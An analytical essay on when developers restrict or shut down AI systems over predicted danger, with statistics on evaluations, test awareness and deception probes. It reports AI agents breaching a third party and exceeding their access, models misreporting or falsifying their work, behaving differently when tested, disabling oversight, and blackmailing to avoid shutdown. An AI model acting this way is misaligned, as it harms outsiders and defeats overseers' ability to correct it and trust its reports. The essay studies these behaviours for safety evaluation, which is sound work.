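# Restricting or shutting down AI systems on predicted dangerous behaviour

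## What it means to act on a predicted danger

Developers and governments sometimes withhold, restrict or shut down an AI system before it has caused harm, because tests or forecasts indicate that it would. OpenAI did this in late September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the model went ahead with tasks in internal tests without asking permission, sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It was also better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks unaided. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

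No member of the public had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision rested on a prediction that the model would behave with users as it had with testers. That prediction requires that the tests resemble real work closely enough, that the behaviour recur often enough to matter, and that the safeguards around the model miss some of it. An evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, gives direct evidence only about the system's behaviour in that test. Its behaviour in deployment, meaning real use by the public or inside the company that built it, has to be inferred. Cancelling a public launch addresses only the risk from public use. Many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents, as Mint noted, involved internal models that the company never planned to release.

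### Three grounds for acting

A developer may restrict a system because it, or one much like it, has already done harm. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that work through long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause still rested on a prediction, since it was meant to stop similar agents from causing another breach. But the evidence was better than a test can supply, because nobody had to ask whether the conditions resembled the real world.

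Most real restrictions rest on dangerous behaviour that developers see in tests or training before it has hurt anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra is one case. Another is the pause in training that OpenAI began in September 2026, after a research model gained internet access that it should not have had. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company had tightened its security and cut the models off from the internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A system can also give grounds for restriction without misbehaving, by performing well on a dangerous task that testers set it.

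Behaviour in a test can still cause actual harm, so the setting does not separate these cases from harm already done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in a test, but their case differs because the effects reached an organisation that had no part in it. The September incident is borderline because the research model queried a public chatbot, but OpenAI said that it contained the incident and that its monitoring had flagged it within 15 minutes.

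The remaining ground for restricting a system is a forecast alone, before the system has shown any dangerous behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acted on a modest forecast in 2025. Its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the company's stricter protections against weapons misuse and theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's decision to start building them because it expected that models in the near future might need them. Some people forecast far greater danger. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". CBS News reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, called such warnings "doomsday narratives", and that the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought they were "becoming a panic".

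A forecast that isn't based on observed behaviour is hard to argue about, because there is nothing to retest and no specific defect for the developer to fix. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but note that many of the scenarios depend on capabilities no system has yet demonstrated. They break each scenario into steps (a first failure, its spread, failed attempts to intervene, and failure to recover) and argue that evidence for one step should not be treated as evidence for the whole sequence. By that standard, the Hugging Face breach is evidence that agents can escape a test and damage a third party, but it provides little evidence for the later steps. This suggests that a forecast alone, though still a reason to act, justifies modest preparation, such as Anthropic's, more easily than switching a system off.

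A decision can rest on both harm already done and predicted danger. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that another upcoming model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have extremely dangerous hacking skills. Because that model had played no part in the breach, the breach was evidence about the kind of system OpenAI was building, and only the test results concerned the model itself.

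### Capability, propensity and "we cannot rule it out"

Predictions of danger also differ in whether they concern capability or propensity. A capability prediction is that a system can do something dangerous if it tries or is asked. A propensity prediction is about how often the system will actually do something dangerous in given conditions. A system can have a dangerous capability but little propensity to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

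OpenAI's judgement of GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026 is a capability prediction. The company's safety framework (a developer's published rules on which test results require which safeguards or pauses) sets a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks that use them, without human direction. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of this skill, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on recent flaws of this sort. Experts also had the model test a hardened browser and operating system, and it found new flaws and turned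 them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from these results that the model met the threshold, though they do not show how often Astra would attack anything unasked.

OpenAI gave its models the hardest problems from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, in a simulated setting with tempting targets nearby, and counted how often a model went after those targets instead of its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. The models ran without their normal safeguards and were instructed to develop exploits. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an evaluation in similar terms but puts Sol's rate at 48%, so OpenAI's own figure varies with the version of the test.

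The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got the opposite ranking. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-bounds software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The safeguards were off here too, and the institute cautioned that the model's awareness that it was in a simulation could have affected some of its behaviour.

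Part of the disagreement may come from what each test counts. OpenAI counted attempts and the institute counted completed attacks, and a completed attack takes skill as well as inclination:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Propensity is the first factor on the right and capability is roughly the second. A model that attempts an attack in half of its runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts completes an attack in 5% of runs, as does a model that attempts one in a tenth of its runs and succeeds half the time. If two models are equally inclined to attack, the more skilled one will complete more attacks and so look worse on that count. Greater skill cannot be the whole explanation, because Astra completed many attacks in the institute's simulations and so must have attempted them. Its result of zero in OpenAI's test did not carry over to those simulations.

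A developer also cannot infer a model's propensity for dangerous behaviour from its capabilities, or the reverse. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to behave safely. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also treats the two separately. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires developers to examine a model's propensities and its "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) as well as its capabilities.

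A dangerous capability leads to harm when a malicious user asks for it, so the natural remedy is to control who may ask for what. A model with a bad propensity can cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI notes that this second danger exists during internal development as well as after release, so restricting customers does not reduce it while the model is still being developed.

Developers often act on the weaker claim that they cannot rule out a danger. On 7 August, more than three weeks before it declared that Astra met the Critical level, OpenAI said only that "we cannot rule out" the possibility. Someone who thought the probability was 10% could agree with that statement, and so could someone who thought it was 60%. It still had immediate consequences. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it was pausing internal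 work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

Anthropic's rules require stronger protections when a model reaches a danger threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must keep the protections in place until it shows that the model is safe enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under those protections in May 2025 while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

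Taken literally, such a rule would apply to nearly every advanced model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability or behaviour. But OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical, so it was evidently willing to treat the Critical level as ruled out for that model. In practice, "we cannot rule it out" seems to mean that the probability is high enough to worry the company. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number for that threshold, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the company applies the phrase consistently.

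### Who bears the loss

Whatever the prediction, the system is either dangerous or harmless, and the developer either restricts it or leaves it alone. Danger and restrictions both come in degrees, but this simple version is enough to show which outcomes cause losses. A false alarm is a prediction of danger about a system that would have been harmless, and a miss is a prediction of safety about a system that turns out to be dangerous.

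| | The developer restricts it | The developer leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The system is dangerous | Harm avoided. The developer loses income and honest users lose a useful tool. | Miss. Users and outsiders suffer the harm; the developer pays for repairs and loses trust. |
| The system is harmless | False alarm. The developer and its users bear the same losses, and nobody is safer for it. | No loss beyond the cost of testing. |

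A missed danger often harms people who had no dealings with the developer. The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. These organisations had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

Restricting an AI system first hurts its developer and customers, even when the danger is real. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with tighter default limits on hacking-related requests. According to Infobae, the company acknowledged that these limits obstruct some legitimate research into security flaws, and that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. This can also hurt outsiders, because flaws that researchers fail to find remain in widely used software. Anthropic likewise concedes that its protections may produce "false positives", meaning harmless individual requests that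 the filters block. These errors differ from a false alarm about the whole system, because a filter can block thousands of harmless requests to a system that really is dangerous.

Missed dangers are also easier to discover than false alarms. The victim of a breach can complain, but nobody will see how GPT-6.1 Astra would have treated the public. Partial restrictions are easier to correct. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it kept testing the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

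The mildest available measure is to limit what some users may ask for. A stricter one is a hold, which temporarily restricts training, release or use and sets a date or condition for review. Cancelling a release is stricter still. Suspension goes further and switches a system off, but keeps its state and its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) so that it can run again. Deletion, the most severe measure, destroys the weights and cannot be undone.

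A bad test result does not by itself settle which of these to choose. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its own work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. OpenAI's own tests had found that this model, too, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met. Whoever makes such a choice must first estimate how likely the behaviour is in real use, then judge how far to trust that estimate, given how earlier predictions have failed. They must also decide at what probability a given restriction does more good than harm, whether to act on present evidence or wait for more, and whether the system itself has any claim against being shut down. They must then choose a measure and say what would lift it. At present, the authority to decide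 all this usually lies with the company that built the system and hopes to sell it.

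## Estimating how likely the dangerous behaviour is

A developer who wants to act on a prediction must first state it in a form that later evidence could contradict. A usable prediction describes the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it occurred. The claim that a model "is deceptive" is too vague. The prediction also specifies the conditions, including which tools the model has and whether its safeguards are on, and gives a rate or probability for a stated period or number of uses.

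Researchers at OpenAI made forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.4, which the company released in March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) predicted, for example, that 25.1 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations would contain hateful content during the two weeks starting one week after release. The measured rate was 39.0, so the forecast was about 36% too low.

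Test results often lack some of these parts. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's attack rate of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra applies only to a simulation without safeguards. To predict the rate in customer use, somebody would have to estimate how often real use creates similar conditions and how often the safeguards would stop the attack.

The number of uses matters because even a very low rate produces failures if people use a model often enough. If a model fails in a share p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others, then over n uses:

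P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a model that fails once in a million uses, this comes to 0.1% over 1,000 uses and 95% over 3 million.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and it never misbehaves. Its true failure rate may be zero, but the model may also fail so rarely that the testers missed it by luck. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

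(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p. After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For a model with 100 million uses a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would require 300 million clean tests.

The rule can be applied to results from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tested how honestly AI agents report on everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, when something puts pressure on them to mislead the user. An automated judge compared each report with a log of the agent's actions. Among the runs with a clear verdict, the judge found 7 misleading reports in 405 by GPT-6 Astra (1.7%) and none in 472 by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

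The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.64% for Opus 5. But the benchmark's 477 test cases come from only 257 original tasks. If cases built from the same task tend to have similar results, the evidence is closer to that from 257 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 1.2%, which isn't far below Astra's measured rate.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed failures when they searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that were not already on their list. They assumed the search would reliably find a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. They found none, which under those assumptions put the upper bound for any new behaviour at about 0.003%.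 The 3/n rule would have given 0.0004%. At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 0.003% would mean roughly 3,000 cases daily.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

Even when a model passes every test, some queries may have come much closer than others to producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal ninety-nine times and a dangerous answer once. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that a reply to it will show the behaviour being tested for. Testers can estimate it by sending the query many times. If they are looking for one particular answer, they can instead calculate it from the probability the model assigns to each successive word of that answer.

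Much of the danger tends to come from a few unusually risky queries, so the researchers forecast how risky the worst query becomes as the number of queries grows. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reaches 1 in 1,000, or 10^−3. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the queries are ten times rarer. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold step, the next exponents are 2.25 and 1.69. The worst query among 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about 0.6% of the time, and the worst among 100,000 about 2% of the time. The testers can make these forecasts from only 1,000 different queries, possibly without ever having seen a failure.

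The general version gives each query a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. The researchers then draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. They assume a common type of distribution (the Gumbel type), for which the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst query among n, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

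The same fit gives the probability of at least one failure in a whole deployment, which can be high even when no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 queries for each topic, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.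 Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, because a forecast of 10 failures a day would count as accurate by this measure if the true number were 1 or 100. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. But many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, and the average difference between forecast and true probability was under 0.02.

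The researchers also tried the method on propensity. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business gives a model before putting it to work, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases where no instructions in the small test had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does with real tools.

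All of these results assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their requests to the model's replies, or users who find new purposes for the model. A fit based on ten scores also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test set, although developers' models answer billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would mean forecasting across six orders of magnitude. The researchers expect the trend to hold that far but have not shown that it does.

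### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues collected users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the results of a tool. The share of replies showing each misbehaviour served as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with it and compared the two rates. Because the messages came from real users, the method also reduced evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested.

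The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the model's release but finalized them before looking at the outcomes.

The simplest question for a developer is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared their simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that had provoked misbehaviour. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the older tests in 7 of 13 (54%). The gap was narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16 of 27. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation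 got the direction right for about 84% of changes of at least 1.5 times.

The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here. Some of the misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the study's published rates is just under 0.9 both for the simulation and for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

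Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing will change, which takes a developer almost no effort. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the 9 that were more stable. Developers can't use this difference to decide when to rely on the simulation, because they learn which behaviours have changed only after release.

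The better argument for simulation is that it can predict an increase, which assuming no change cannot do. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. With that forecast, a developer would have known before release to expect the rate to roughly triple.

But the simulation also gave false reassurance. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

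Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated setting and the real product. When they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so a change in what users asked could not be the main cause. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the product's setting, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the mismatch they suspect was mainly responsible, but a prediction made with the repaired method would be better evidence than this calculation.

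The researchers also corrected mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One had made the older tests look worse than they were, and another had done the same to the no-change assumption, so the corrections weakened the case for simulation in both comparisons. Simulation's advantage over the older tests on forecast rates was still statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.047), and the researchers warn against treating it as confirmed.

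Even an accurate simulation of this size reveals little about rare catastrophic acts. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about ten times daily. Testers could replay a larger share of risky conversations and correct for the imbalance afterwards. But people held those conversations with an older model, so few of them will give the new model an opportunity to use any dangerous ability its predecessor lacked.

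The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, coding agents and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and it regenerated only one reply per conversation. Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face take many steps, each depending on the results of the previous one. Testers cannot let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it might cause the harm they are trying to predict.

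OpenAI's researchers had a second model imitate the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's own staff. When this model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, its imitation was hard to detect. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked that access. The comparison measures how realistic the simulated sessions look, and forecasts based on them could still be wrong.

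Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. An independent auditor could therefore roughly check a developer's claims without seeing its private records, at least for chat.

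### Reading a model's internal activations

Counting failures works only if the grader can recognise them, and a well-written lie may look like an honest answer. Some researchers therefore look for signs of deception in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations from honest and deceptive examples. The probe scores each new piece of text and flags it if the score is above a threshold the researchers have chosen. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest text (false positives).

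Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false statements in the reports that agents gave their users. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the runs that contained a false report. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. Runs in the benchmark lasted 16 turns on average, so if false positives are independent across turns, the probe would flag more than half of honest runs at least once at the 5% setting.

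These figures come from only 37 deceptive runs, of which the probe caught 7 at the 1% threshold and 21 at the 2% threshold. The reports were written by Google's Gemini models, but the researchers fed the transcripts into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used the probe on that model's activations. This lets an outsider check a model whose internals are secret, but it can't show what was happening inside that model when it misreported its work.

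*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more favourable results from testing probes on agents that sabotaged their assigned tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a separate AI monitor or the agent's own reports. The probes also kept improving as the researchers added training examples, up to about 153,000.

The main doubt is whether probes that detect lies produced for an experiment will also detect lies that a model tells without instruction. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated truthful answers almost perfectly from lies the model was instructed to tell, but barely distinguished them from lies it told without instruction. The overall score combined both kinds of lie, which hid this weakness.

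Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), working at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's sex or a habit of deliberately failing at maths. One established type of probe had scored 85% on lies that researchers had prompted, but it scored only 52% on the trained models. The score is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 50%. The best probe scored 65% on the trained models. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 82%, but the researchers had selected cases in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

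Small technical choices can also change the measured detection rate. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the study, found a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The absence of a probe alert is therefore weak evidence of honesty. If a probe catches only a fifth of deceptive runs, the upper bound on the rate of deception after n tests without a confirmed lie rises from 3/n to 15/n.

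### What these estimates can justify

A clean test record can justify a limited release more easily than an unlimited one. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can expect no more than about three failures in a trial of 10,000 similar uses. Elicitation probabilities can extend the estimate to perhaps a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, if the developer allows for it being wrong by a factor of ten or more. But neither method justifies confidence about determined attackers or about uses unlike those the testers sampled.

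Replayed conversations can justify delaying a release to fix a common fault, as the forecast about lying about tools would have done. A reassuring forecast deserves less weight, given the calculator case, and it cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely. A flag from a probe justifies a closer look at the transcript. By itself, it would rarely justify withdrawing a model, because the probability that a flagged model is dangerous also depends on the base rate, the share of similar models that are dangerous.

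For rare catastrophic acts, a developer often has better evidence about a model's capability than about its propensity. A model that cannot carry out an attack even with expert help is unlikely to complete one, even if it tries. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about hacking once it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It then needed evidence that the model would almost never attempt a serious attack and that safeguards would stop the attempts it did make. None of these methods can yet measure a rate of attempts that low.

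## How predictions go wrong

Running more tests reduces the uncertainty from a small sample, but it does not correct the error when every test differs from real use in the same way. If a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, every clean result is misleading, no matter how many tests are run. Such errors have led assessors to overestimate some dangers and miss others, and most leave signs that an assessor can look for.

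### When the model recognises the test

A model's awareness that it is being tested can hide a danger in two ways, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS. The model may do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, because showing them could lead to retraining or withdrawal. It may also act more honestly in a test of how it tends to behave than it would in use. But awareness can also cause a false alarm, if a model misbehaves because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real.

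Assessors usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts and counting the runs in which it mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that the share of such runs had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives Apollo's more recent results, which were 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. When Astra reasoned at its maximum effort, the rate was 50.6%.

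In an Apollo test that simulated a research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra, because the model was so often aware of being tested and Apollo had only three days to run the tests.

An assessor can work out how much awareness might be hiding. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of its runs and never misbehaves in those. Then:

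rate when unaware = measured rate / (1 − a)

If Astra recognised the test in half of its runs, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, still only a hundredth of Sol's. To explain the whole gap between the two models, Astra would need to have recognised the test in about 99.5% of runs. The runs in which its output showed awareness of the test are therefore too few to account for the improvement. Apollo's caution makes more sense if Astra often recognised tests without this showing in its output.

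Models can distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated, which was "not always verbalized". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless somebody asks.

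The models also mistook real work for tests. On a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test), six models rated transcripts of real coding sessions about 0.5 on average. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test might therefore behave well in much of its real work too, which would make its test results less misleading than its awareness of tests suggests.

Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did in its ChatGPT study, reduces the problem but may not remove it. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation looked depended partly on which model had written it, even after they replaced the last nine messages.

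Anthropic directly tested whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by suppressing a pattern in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. Zvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's report, in which it found that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful requests, and had little effect on others. According to a passage from the same report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Opus 4.6 with the pattern suppressed misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 normally did.

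Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or it might recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks artificial, in which case the same defence would work in real use. The experiment cannot show which is correct. A single awareness rate also does not show what the model believes the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different beliefs lead to different behaviour, and that a model is more likely to comply with a request it takes for a test of its capabilities.

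Astra never attacked the tempting targets that OpenAI planted in one test, but OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning often turned to how the test worked, mostly to whether the task was impossible on purpose. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, could not rule out that the model was faking good behaviour. That remains possible, but suspecting that a task is impossible is different from spotting a planted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did mention the planted targets in its reasoning, and still attacked them in about half of its runs.

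An assessor can compare how often a model mentions being tested in a test and in real use, then recalculate the test result without the runs that mention it. OpenAI did this when it simulated 54,218 coding tasks by its staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. An automated monitor flagged seriously objectionable behaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test.

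So awareness that the models expressed did not produce this improvement. The check cannot detect unexpressed awareness, and it relies on an AI monitor to read the models' reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's methods, warns that when the graders come from the same family as the model, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Scenarios built to produce bad behaviour

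Researchers often study rare misbehaviour by building situations that invite it, and the rates they find depend on how strongly those situations encourage it. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), 16 models from several developers worked with the emails of a fictional company. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of this research, describes the best-known scenario. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

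An instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it. Anthropic stressed that the scenario was artificial and that it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with experiments in the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers claimed to have taught language to apes. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human motives into the behaviour they saw, and lacked a strong theory to test.

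For an assessor, the practical problem is that the blackmail scenario supplies only part of a forecast:

rate in real use = P(situation arises) × P(blackmail, given the situation)

If a model blackmails somebody in half of the situations an experiment sets up, and one real task in 10 million creates such a situation, the real rate of blackmail is one in 20 million tasks. The experiment estimates how often the model blackmails somebody in those situations, not how often those situations arise.

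Researchers who run these tests reply that they are looking for what a model might do under pressure, and do not claim to measure how often it will. Apollo described its 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 model this way. Those tests also included a comparison that critics want. O1 tried to disable the software monitoring it in about 5% of runs when it had a strongly worded goal, and in less than 1% without that wording. The wording therefore caused most of the behaviour, but some of it occurred without the wording.

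Models from different developers behaved similarly in experiments by separate groups, which makes it less likely that one odd model or one badly written scenario explains the results. But all the groups built situations in which harmful behaviour would help the model reach its goal. Their results show that such behaviour is widespread in these situations. They don't show how often the situations arise in real work.

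Contrived scenarios can also give false reassurance once developers train against them, because a score near zero on a famous scenario may show only that the developer has dealt with that scenario. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI had cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19%, and that its newer models scored at or near zero. In different tests, it found other troubling behaviours, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

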